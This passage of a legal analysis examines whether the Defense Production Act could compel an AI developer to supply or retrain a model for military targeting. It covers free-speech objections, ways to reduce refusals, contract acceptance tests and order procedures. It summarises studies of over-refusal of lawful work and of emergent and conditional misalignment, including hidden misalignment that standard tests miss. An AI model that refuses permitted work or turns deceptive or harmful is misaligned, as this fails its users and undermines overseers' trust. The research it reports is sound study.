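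The precedent is narrower than it looks, however, because the industry already made the ingredients. Agent Orange was a mixture, in equal parts, of forms of two herbicides that had been on the market since the 1940s, and the military specified how to combine them. In the table's terms, the mixture falls somewhere between a configuration and a new item. The military's control over the formula also resembles a power that Commerce claimed in the Federal Register in 2014, which was to use directives to control an item's size, shape and type.

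The companies filled these orders well before 1984, when Commerce issued the present regulation, so nobody tested them against § 700.13(c)(2) as it now stands. More importantly, none of the companies asked the Supreme Court whether the government could compel production. They had made the herbicide, settled with the veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, and wanted the government to reimburse them. The Court took the orders as given and decided who would bear the cost. A judge might give this unchallenged practice some weight as evidence of what officials and companies thought the Act allowed in the 1960s, but it is not a holding.

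The military also gave the companies a formula for what to put into the drum, and a chemist could analyse a sample to see whether they had complied. Nobody can write a comparable formula for a model that accepts targeting requests and is otherwise unchanged. The department could specify only a result, such as a refusal rate below 5 per cent on an agreed set of requests, and leave the developer to work out how to achieve it. That would be an order for research, and "a service not performed" is a natural description of such research if the developer does not sell it.

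## Weigh the free speech objection to forced retraining

Even if a court decides that the Defense Production Act authorises an order for "Version 4, modified to decline no more than 5 per cent of lawful targeting requests", the developer could argue that the First Amendment forbids it. The amendment limits what the government can make people say as well as what it can stop them from saying. In 1943, the Supreme Court struck down a state rule that made schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance.

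The strength of this objection depends on what the order demands. If the department only removes a use limit, it changes a commercial agreement. The developer's engineers write nothing new, and the company can still say publicly that autonomous strikes are wrong. An order for new training would make those engineers write or choose examples of the model helping with a strike, and reward the model for helping. Rozenshtein calls it "genuinely unsettled" whether this would compel the company to express values it rejects.

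### Özden's argument about training

Özden, in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, a blog post written while the author was a law student at Cornell, gives a detailed version of the objection. It builds on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The argument has five steps:

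1. The government may not force anyone to create an expressive work whose message they reject.
2. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document of about 30,000 words on how the model should behave, expresses the company's moral views.
3. Training a model on the constitution is also expressive, because researchers have to judge whether the model refuses too much or too little, and when to stop.
4. The resulting weights are the finished work. They contain the constitution's values much as a website's code contains its designer's words and pictures.
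5. Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting the constitution and training a model on the new version.

The argument does not require a court to decide whether a model's outputs are its developer's speech. Özden thinks this matters under the Defense Production Act because, if the First Amendment protected only outputs, the department could order the developer to retrain the model and hand over the weights. The department would then run the model itself, and the outputs would no longer be the developer's speech.

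The claim that only a new constitution for Claude would have satisfied the department is easy to attack as an account of the 2026 dispute. The department demanded a different contract term, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual. Özden infers that Claude Gov might have refused the banned tasks anyway, but no court has found that it would have.

A rated order that specified a lower refusal rate would mostly remove this weakness, since the developer couldn't fill it by changing a contract. But the developer might reach the target by training on a few thousand military examples, without changing its published constitution. An article in Lawfare describes an AI constitution as both a published statement of values and "an operative control mechanism". The government could argue that it wants to change only the mechanism and that the developer may publish whatever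 it likes.

The weakest premise of the free speech objection to forced retraining is that a model's weights are an expressive work. In *303 Creative*, both sides had agreed beforehand that the websites would be expressive, so the Court did not have to say what makes a work expressive. The government would not agree that a model is expressive. The researchers' use of judgement does not establish it either. Engineers use judgement when they design a car's brakes, including moral judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but nobody thinks brakes are speech. The developer can reply that a model, unlike brakes, produces sentences, and often explains why it declines a request.

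### Editorial choices made through an algorithm

The developer's best authority for that reply is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that stopped large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts but explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own written standards to decide what appears in its main feed. Those choices keep their First Amendment protection even if the platform carries almost everything and excludes only a few kinds of post. That should help a developer whose model answers nearly every request and declines a few on principle.

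In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. On this view, a company makes editorial choices, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and shapes its guardrails.

Some justices had doubts about decisions made by AI. Justice Barrett thought the First Amendment protects people who decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to find them. But she asked whether anyone has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful. Justice Alito pointed out that even the people who build such systems may not understand the systems' decisions. Barrett's doubts carry particular weight because the majority needed her vote, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly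 Narrow Class*.

Under Barrett's distinction, some of a model's refusals could count as expression while others do not. If a developer decides that its model should not choose targets, writes that down and trains the model to comply, people made the choice that the model's refusals reflect. The same model might also refuse to summarise a howitzer's maintenance manual, though nobody chose that refusal. An order limited to such mistakes would override no editorial decision. A company lawyer should therefore collect the written guidelines and grading instructions behind each refusal that the company wants to defend as expression.

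The lower courts have given little guidance. In 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's outputs were protected speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, supported an appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government would otherwise have almost limitless power over what AI systems tell people. The case settled, so no higher court resolved the question.

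FIRE and several other groups also supported Anthropic in the California case. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) argues that Claude's safeguards are expressive choices by the people who designed them. It cites a March 2026 ruling in which another federal court in California applied First Amendment scrutiny to an AI company's claims. It also quotes a 2025 article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote that requiring companies to train models on specified principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech".

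Abiri's wording is cautious, and FIRE and Barthold are both advocates, so a judge would find little neutral authority on training choices. Much of the debate is about outputs instead, and some of it does not help a developer facing a rated order. For example, Barthold's other main argument is that the public has a right to receive information from AI, but under a rated order the recipient is the department, which wants more answers.

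### A tool for the government's own use

The government can reply that it is buying a tool for its own work and leaving the public's models alone. Barthold partly agrees, writing that President Trump's 2025 order requiring models used by federal agencies to be politically neutral "just might be constitutional" because the government may control its own speech. But that power does not obviously let the government force someone else to write its words. A city can display a portrait of its mayor, for example, but it would struggle to justify forcing an unwilling artist to paint one.

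The government would add that nobody would blame the developer for what the model tells an officer, especially on a classified system that the public never sees. It would rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), or *FAIR*. Congress had threatened to withhold federal funds from universities unless their law schools gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's employment policies and said the law forced them to speak.

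The Court upheld the law. It said that schools are not speaking when they host job interviews, that students would not assume a school agreed with the recruiters, and that the schools remained free to protest. Some schools would have to send emails announcing the military's visits, but the Court considered this a minor consequence of a rule about conduct.

The attribution point helps the government less than it appears to. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court explained that *FAIR* rested on the fact that the schools were not engaged in expression, and that a company that is can claim protection even if nobody would attribute the unwanted message to it. So the government would still have to show that the model is not expressive. Forced writing is also a burden in itself, and a ghostwriter compelled to draft a speech has a complaint even if the audience never learns who wrote it.

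*FAIR* supports the government more strongly when the government asks for equal treatment. A law school had to send emails for the military only if it sent them for other recruiters. By the same reasoning, a developer that already sells a less restricted variant would have a weak free speech objection to selling it to the department. The case gives much less support to an order requiring a developer to write training examples it has written for no one else.

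### Functional code

Another reply is that the order regulates what a machine does. The same point came up in the San Bernardino iPhone case, which ended without a ruling on it. Apple said an order to write software disabling its own safety features would compel it to speak, according to Quartz's *Apple claims that forcing it to unlock an iPhone violates the First*. Relatives of the victims answered in their *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Clayborn, Godoy and colleagues, 2016) that the order to Apple lawfully compelled commercial speech in the form of functional code.

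Courts have disagreed about when computer code counts as speech. Around 1999 and 2000, two federal appeals courts treated source code, the version that programmers read and write, as expressive in cases about professors who wanted to publish encryption programs. The Sixth Circuit compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, which it later withdrew, did not decide whether object code, the version meant only for computers to read, is also expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

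In February 2026, the Third Circuit reconsidered these cases in a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on sharing files for 3D-printed guns. It compared purely functional code to a car engine, which a mechanic adjusts until it works. The court accepted that code could be protected, but said Defense Distributed, the company that shared the files, had not presented enough facts to show that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). The gun safety group Everytown welcomed the decision, and Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* explains that the "mere possibility of expressive use" is not enough and that the party claiming protection must prove such a use.

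Under that test, a developer would do better to point to the language its model produces and the written principles behind it than to rely on the weights alone. Nobody can read billions of numbers as programmers read source code, so the weights look more like object code. People cannot read the data on a video game disc either, but the Supreme Court has protected video games since 2011 because of what players see and hear.

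The department's intended use could still count against the developer. Everytown reports that the Third Circuit compared code to navigational charts, which courts have denied protection. A ranked list of strike sites looks more like a chart than an essay. The law here may soon change, because Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide when the First Amendment covers code. A lawyer should check whether the Court has agreed to hear the case.

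### Security needs and the standard of review

If retraining is expressive, the government can still try to justify compelling it, and the outcome may depend on which test the court applies. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. The more lenient test in *FAIR* applies to rules about conduct that burden speech only incidentally. It requires a substantial interest that the government would serve less effectively without the rule. If another company's model already ranks the sites, an order to retrain would probably fail strict scrutiny. It might well pass the lenient test, because the Supreme Court said in *FAIR* that the existence of other methods did not matter.

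The order's wording and purpose would affect which test a court applied. A 5 per cent refusal limit on a list of military tasks reads like a product specification. An order to train the model in "patriotic" values would target the company's viewpoint and be much harder to defend. The government would have to explain why Hegseth, when he announced Anthropic's exclusion, said the department would move to a "more patriotic" service.

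FIRE argues that strict scrutiny applies even when national security is at stake, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court did apply a demanding test in that case, but it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful advocacy, and gave considerable weight to officials' judgement about the danger. A developer should therefore expect a judge to take the department's needs seriously under either test.

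The government would also quote *FAIR*'s statement that judicial deference is "at its apogee" when Congress legislates to raise and support armies. But in *FAIR* Congress had specifically required equal access for recruiters, whereas it has never specifically authorised anyone to order a model retrained. A court would therefore be deferring to an official's judgement under a general statute. A court might also find that no justification is enough. Özden notes that the opinion in *303 Creative* reads more like a flat ban on compelled speech than an application of strict scrutiny, but doubts that the Court meant to go that far.

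### Compulsion without retaliation

The 2026 rulings on Claude addressed a different claim, retaliation. According to the D.C. Circuit majority, as quoted in Reason, a company must show that its protected speech caused the government to take materially adverse action against it. Anthropic failed only on causation, because the majority attributed the company's exclusion to the rejected contract term.

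A developer that objects to forced retraining would not have to prove that kind of motive, because an official may not compel a company to make new public statements even if the official admires its existing ones. The majority also said that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a contractual relationship it considered a security risk. That protects the government's freedom to stop buying from a company, but it does not establish that the government can make the company build something. The contract-term finding would help the government more in defending an order that only removed a use limit.

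### Clauses, filters and training

The free speech objection is weakest against the forced removal of a contract clause. FIRE treats Anthropic's usage policy, like its training choices, as an expression of the company's values, and the policy does explain what the company believes. But a use limit works by creating a legal duty, and *FAIR* rejects the idea that conduct becomes speech whenever someone explains the reason for it. The Court's example was a person who refuses to pay income tax in protest but still owes it.

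The objection to removing a safety filter is stronger. People at the company may have written the categories that the filter blocks, much as a platform writes standards for its feed, so *Moody* fits filters fairly well. But switching off a filter on the department's account does not make anyone write anything, and the answers go to one customer instead of the public. If the order also required the company to write a system prompt telling the model that autonomous strikes are acceptable, the company would have to express in writing a view it rejects. The department could avoid that problem by writing the prompt itself.

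The free speech objection is strongest against an order for new training, especially if the refusals follow a written principle and the developer's staff would have to produce the examples that undo it. The government could weaken the objection by offering to have its own staff do the training. In the iPhone case, the U.S. government (2016) suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and electronic signature if it preferred not to write the software. A similar offer would spare the developer creating a model it objects to, but the department would need the weights, which many developers never sell.

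## Change a model's refusals and test the result

If the developer agrees to supply a model that refuses less, or a court holds that it must, the developer's engineers can rewrite the model's instructions, change the safety filter, train the existing model further or train a new one. The lawyers have to describe the result precisely enough for a test to show whether the developer has delivered it.

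### Four ways to reduce refusals

The engineers should first find out which part of the system produces the refusals, because an easy change may remove most of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a test of wrongful refusals with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. The filter therefore caused almost three-quarters of the refusals. Switching it off would let the blocked prompts reach the model, which might still refuse some of them.

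The table compares the four changes for a large commercial model. The times and costs are rough estimates because developers rarely publish their actual figures.

| Change | Time | Cost | Reversibility | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours or days, plus testing | Lowest | Restore the old text | Can affect every answer given under those instructions |
| Filter changed | Hours or days, longer if other customers share it | Low | Restore the old settings | None on the model, but dangerous requests may also get through |
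| Further training | Weeks or months, much of it for preparing examples and testing | Higher | Return to the saved earlier weights | Can change answers on unrelated subjects |
| New model | Months | Highest | Return to the old model | Anything may change |

Returning to the earlier weights also discards whatever the model gained from the new training, since engineers cannot reliably remove one side effect and keep the other changes. A developer that hosts the model can switch back quickly, but it cannot recall weights it has handed over.

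Developers who train a model further also have to deal with refusals that spread to harmless requests, as with the howitzer manual. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), small models trained to refuse toxic prompts also refused more than 20 per cent of prompts that only seemed toxic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that training on harmless examples closely matched to the harmful ones reduced such mistakes while keeping the model safe on harmful prompts. An order to correct these mistakes would therefore require something developers already try to do, whereas an order to accept targeting requests would require them to reverse a refusal they may have intended and stop the change from spreading.

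### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task could make it behave badly on many others, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. A version trained on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20 per cent on eight questions Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

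Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again. They then took 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and trained each one twice. Three became misaligned once, and only two did both times. Both of those had more than 200 billion weights. The department would probably want a large model, so this is a reason for caution, although two models are weak evidence that larger models are more prone to the effect.

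Other replications suggest that the effect depends heavily on details of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The trained models tended to behave worse on prompts that were closer to the training data, as measured inside the original model (the average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73). Presenting the same content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut the effect by 52.5 per cent on average.

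A fix for misalignment may be as fragile as the misalignment itself. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to fix the model, which then resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

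Developers can sometimes avoid or suppress misalignment caused by training. In five of the seven training runs where an open model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the effect by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the intended skill. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

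But a remedy can also hide the problem from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25 per cent when the researchers told it to format its answers as code. Some misalignment also remained when they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. A department that sends requests through its own software templates should therefore test the model with those templates as well as with plain questions.

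A single safety score can also hide what has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways. The researchers also compared each model with its earlier version on the same prompts. A contracting officer could do the same to avoid blaming the new training for a fault that the old model already had.

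### Training that only reduces refusals

Most of these experiments trained models on bad answers, whereas a developer filling the department's order would train on good answers to lawful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a defence ministry trying to avoid excessive refusals could accidentally produce a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems, but they did not test this. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, warns that trying to make an AI obey all orders "Risks Emergent Misalignment". But obeying every order, lawful or not, is a much broader aim than performing a list of lawful tasks.

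The best direct evidence points against the ministry scenario because it shows that losing refusals and becoming malicious can happen separately. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7 per cent for misalignment because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general malice. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but handled harmful questions much as before.

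The better-supported risk is that refusals disappear where nobody wanted them to. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) reduced two small models' refusals in one subject and measured the effect on six others. They call the spread emergent misalignment, though they measured refusals rather than malice. The table shows results for one of the models, Mistral 7B, after training to reduce its refusals in a category called safety. The last column shows results when the researchers added examples of refusals to keep in the other subjects.

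| Share of test prompts refused | Before | After training | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% | 37% | 41% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 70% |
| Bias | 97% | 40% | 57% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 17% | 26% |
| Privacy | 28% | 10% | 18% |

The added examples fully restored refusals about cybersecurity but only some of those about bias. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59.1 to 58.0 per cent after the original training, so an agency that checked only general ability would have missed the change. Both models were far smaller than anything the department is likely to order, and a careful developer of a large model might do better. Even so, the result is a good reason to include subjects outside the order in the acceptance test.

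Removing refusals can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with them. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models with versions altered to refuse less, using 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, yet the altered versions predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one case and 7.4 in the other. In *ToolAlignBench* (2026), two models tampered and leaked data less often after a similar change, while two others misbehaved more often. The direction of such changes is hard to predict, so the department should test the altered model on decisions it will support, such as ranking sites by urgency, even if the original model never refused those tasks.

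Changing a model's refusals may also make it worse at its work. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, altered a small military model so that it answered 69.5 per cent of difficult military prompts, up from 3 per cent. Its scores on other military tasks fell by 2 per cent on average. The version that answered the most prompts, 93.1 per cent, scored 14.3 per cent lower on those tasks. The most heavily altered version answered only 82.7 per cent of the prompts and scored 34.2 per cent lower.

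The losses also varied by subject. One version that answered about 80 per cent of the prompts scored 16.2 per cent lower on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, but almost the same as before on one set about combat medicine. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the military needs models trained for military use, without safety data that teaches them to refuse. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and their experiments do not show that such a model would perform better. However, their figures show that an order setting only a maximum refusal rate could leave the department with a more compliant but less accurate model.

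### How often models refuse lawful work

FitzGerald and colleagues also produced the most relevant measurements of military refusals. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might refuse. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The models answered between 1.5 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) and 69.5 per cent (EdgeRunner's own altered model) of the questions. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent. These figures do not show how often a model refuses ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals and developers have since replaced many of the models.

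FitzGerald and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6 per cent of the questions, refused 33.5 per cent outright, gave vague or evasive answers to 6.5 per cent, said it lacked the information for 0.6 per cent and returned nothing for 12.8 per cent. They attribute the blank responses to filters, which they consider much easier to change than the model's own behaviour.

Civilian agencies could face similar problems. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, the kind of work in which the CDC encountered refusals. The models refused 30.2 per cent of all the prompts, and three models refused more than half of those written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of the legitimate requests but only 51.9 per cent of the borderline ones, which suggests that it was responding to something other than the risk. The overall rate rises to 47.3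 per cent if partial answers and failures to respond also count as refusals, so parties to a contract that does not define a refusal could disagree about which rate applies.

Models can also go ahead when they should hold back. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested AI agents on workplace tasks that required them to choose between the two, repeating each task five times. The agents wrongly held back in 28.1 per cent of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and wrongly went ahead in only 1 per cent of the cases where they should have held back. A system that always went ahead would have scored 52.8 per cent overall, despite failing every case where it should have held back. It would also get a perfect score on an acceptance test that counts only refusals as errors.

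### Write a requirement that both sides can test

A contract term such as "The model must not refuse lawful requests" is not testable because it does not specify which requests count or how to measure the result. A workable version might read, "On 2,000 prompts drawn at random from the tasks in Annex A, with the settings in Annex B, the model will decline no more than 2 per cent."

Annex A should list permitted tasks, such as ranking sites from supplied intelligence, with examples of requests inside and outside each task. Reviewers from both sides should label the prompts before anyone runs the model. If they wrongly include 20 unlawful requests among the 2,000 and the model rightly declines all 20, those refusals use up half of the 2 per cent allowance.

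The requirement also has to distinguish refusal from inability. Saying that the intelligence is too old to rank the sites is not a refusal, and neither is ranking them badly. The department should set a separate accuracy standard for each important task, since an average could hide a large drop in one of them. The requirement needs a rule for evasive answers too, or a developer could meet the limit by replacing refusals with useless generalities.

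Annex B should specify the model version, system prompt, filter settings, available tools and degree of randomness in the responses. If the department tests with a system prompt identifying the user as a targeting officer and then deploys the model without it, the test result is weak evidence of how the deployed model will behave. The parties should keep the final prompts sealed until the test so that the developer cannot train on them. If the prompts are classified, the department can supply a similar unclassified set for development.

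People or another model must then classify the responses. FitzGerald and colleagues found that a model working alone often marked full answers as refusals because the military content triggered its own safety training. They got better results by first searching for phrases such as "I can't" and asking the model to judge only the responses that contained them. That method can miss unusually worded refusals, so people should check a sample of the responses with and without those phrases.

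Finally, the test needs prompts that the model should still decline, such as a request to track an American journalist. If the old model answers 3 of 300 such prompts and the new one answers 45, unwanted compliance has risen from 1 to 15 per cent. The department may then not want the new model, even if it meets the refusal limit.

### A worked example with a 2 per cent limit

Suppose the order allows the model to refuse 2 per cent of permitted requests. The department runs 500 tests and counts 15 refusals, which is 3 per cent. The model seems to have failed, but another 500 prompts might have produced 9 refusals or 20. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying refusal rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If *p* is the share refused and *n* the number of tests, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

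(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 15 refusals in 500 tests, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 4.9 per cent. The 2 per cent limit lies inside it, so the test does not show whether the model complies. If the department counts 60 refusals in 2,000 tests, the rate is still 3 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 2.3 to 3.8 per cent. The whole interval is now above the limit, so the model fails.

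The contract should also specify who has the burden of proof when the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 tests, 53 or more refusals put the whole interval above 2 per cent, and 27 or fewer put it all below. With 28 to 52 refusals, the developer passes if the department has to prove a failure, but fails if the developer has to prove compliance. The parties could avoid using the interval by agreeing that a model passes with up to 40 refusals and fails with 41 or more, but then a model with a true rate of exactly 2 per cent would fail nearly half the time. A developer that accepted such a term would have to aim well below the limit.

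These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Fifty prompts run ten times each are less informative than 500 different prompts, because a model that declines a prompt once is likely to decline it again. Repeating a prompt helps measure how consistently the model responds to it, but the tester should not count each repeat as a new case.

An overall limit can also hide the refusals that matter most. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 prompts concern autonomous strikes, and the model refuses 35 of those and 5 of the other 1,900. It has refused exactly 2 per cent and passes by the simple count, but an officer who asks for a strike ranking would be refused about a third of the time. If the department cares about that task, it should set a separate limit for it and run enough tests to measure its refusal rate.

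### What a remaining refusal means in law

A developer would be very unlikely to meet a requirement of zero refusals. If a model declines one permitted request in 1,000 and the department sends 10,000, the expected number of refusals is ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. No test could prove compliance either. Even with no refusals in 500 tests, the confidence interval for the refusal rate extends to about 0.8 per cent, or 80 refusals in 10,000 requests.

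If the order sets a 2 per cent limit, it permits about 200 refusals in those 10,000 requests. One of these refusals is not a breach, even if it comes at a bad time. The department should keep another way to do any task that cannot wait, since the contract allows the model to refuse it occasionally.

If the model fails the agreed test, it does not meet the specification, which is different from the developer defying the order. The developer would usually get a chance to fix it. The Defense Production Act's criminal penalty applies to wilful failures, and a refusal rate alone is weak evidence of intent. Wang and colleagues note that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained without safety data still refused in some domains, although its developer had tried to make it helpful on everything. Evidence of defiance would have to come from the developer's actions, such as training the refusals back in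 after the test or knowingly submitting false results.

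## Answer the order

The priorities regulation requires a supplier to answer a rated order in writing within a fixed time. A company that doesn't answer breaks the rule even if it had good grounds to reject the order. The answer also becomes evidence that Commerce or a judge may later compare with the company's contracts, engineering records and public statements.

### Check that an order exists

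In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and gave Anthropic three days to agree to his terms. The threat, made at a meeting, had no priority rating, delivery date or signed certification, so it was not a rated order and did not start the regulation's deadlines. Rozenshtein points out that a credible enough threat could change the company's behaviour without Hegseth having to win in court.

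Treating a threat as an order is a serious mistake. A company that drops a use limit because an official mentioned the Act has made an ordinary commercial concession. The company will find it harder to call the limit a regular term later, and it may not have the Act's immunity, which protects compliance with a rule, regulation or order. It could cite *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), in which the Fifth Circuit was willing to excuse delays in delivering airliners that the manufacturer blamed partly on informal pressure to put military work first. But that pressure concerned which work came first, not the terms of a licence. The better response to a threat is to start gathering evidence for a reply while there is still time.

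When a document arrives, the lawyer should look for the four required elements. Federal contracts often include the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Defense Priority and Allocation Requirements*, a one-sentence clause certifying that the order is rated, but this clause does not replace the rating, date and signature. The rating must also be one the buyer may use. For example, the General Services Administration must use the symbol K1 on its own DO orders, and may place a DX order only when buying for the Defense or Energy Department under a DX order from that department.

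The lawyer should also check which regulation the order cites, because several departments have their own priority systems. The newest, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), was due for publication on 4 December and follows the Energy Department's rules. An order for a hosted model would normally come under the Commerce Department's system.

If an element is missing, the company should tell the buyer in writing and ask Commerce to determine whether the order is valid, a form of help listed in § 700.52 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It should still count its response time from the day the document arrived, since § 700.13 does not pause the deadline while Commerce decides.

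### Meet the deadlines

The reply deadlines in the table come from the May 2025 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, so a lawyer should check them against the July 2026 changes.

| Step | Time allowed | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a DO order | 15 working days after receipt | § 700.13(d)(1) |
| Accept or reject a DX order | 10 working days after receipt | § 700.13(d)(1) |
| Answer an emergency preparedness order that carries the required statement | The time in the order, but at least 6 hours if the hazard has occurred and 12 if it is imminent | § 700.13(d)(2) |
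| Report a delay after accepting | Immediately, with written confirmation within 1 working day of a verbal notice | § 700.13(d)(3) |
| Commerce responds to a request for adjustment | 25 days, leaving out weekends and government holidays | § 700.80(c) |
| Appeal a denial | Commerce must receive the appeal within 45 days of the company's receiving the denial | § 700.81(b) |
| Commerce decides the appeal | "A reasonable time" | § 700.81(h) |

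A company that rejects an order must give reasons. It should cite the paragraph of § 700.13 it relies on and state the facts that satisfy it, because a ground first raised in a lawsuit looks like an afterthought.

In the first few days, the company should take any questions about what the order means to the contracting officer. It can also ask Commerce's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security for guidance under § 700.93. If the Defense Department placed the order, the company has to seek formal special priorities assistance from the department first, even when the dispute is with the department itself.

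Section 700.80 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a company ask the same Commerce office for an adjustment or exception if it faces an undue or exceptional hardship that others in a similar situation generally do not, or if following the rule would be contrary to the intent of the Act or the regulation. The company can seek relief from a provision of Part 700 or from an official Commerce action, such as a directive. A contracting officer's rated order is neither, so a company that objects to the order's terms should first use its right to reject.

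A company that files a request or an appeal must still comply unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing, so it should ask for that relief in the same letter. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, reports that Commerce's August 2026 order on critical minerals offers both company-specific adjustments and interim relief, so the procedure is still in use.

### Accepting part of an order

Part 700 has no general rule on partial acceptance. A supplier's duty to sell items meant for its own use is capped, so it may accept only part of a larger order. Under § 700.17(d), a buyer may also put rated and unrated quantities on one purchase order, and the supplier then accepts or rejects the rated portion. Both provisions divide an order by quantity, and neither lets a supplier accept an order for the product but strike out one of its conditions.

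A reply such as "we accept, except for clause 4" is therefore risky. Commerce's guidance forbids conditional acceptance, and at common law a reply that changes the terms is usually a rejection and a new offer. The company might start work believing it had a contract when it didn't.

If the order has separately priced lines, accepting one line and rejecting another is probably safe, because each line works much like a separate order. If the objectionable demand is attached to the product itself, the company can reject that line as written and, in the same letter, offer to accept it with the same delivery date but without the demand. Commerce's rule on impossible delivery dates is similar.

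An early telephone call may avoid the problem. Under § 700.16(d), a change agreed on by the supplier and customer does not create a new rated order, so the department can withdraw a demand without restarting the response period.

Rejecting the whole order over one demand is a mistake because it lets the government tell a judge that the company refused to supply a model it sells to everyone else. It also makes a sincere objection to retraining look like a refusal to serve the armed forces at all.

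### Penalties and injunctions

Section 4513 of title 50 makes it a crime to wilfully disobey Title I or an order under it. An older version of *Violations, penalties, and remedies* in the Code of Federal Regulations gives the Act's maximum penalty as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. According to the Federal Register notice, Commerce removed the figures from its regulation in 2024 and now refers readers to the statute.

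The fine could exceed $10,000. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3571, a court can generally fine an organisation up to $200,000 for an offence carrying a year in prison, or twice the gain or loss the offence caused, unless the statute creating the offence expressly exempts it. Section 4513 contains no such exemption. Individual executives can also face prosecution.

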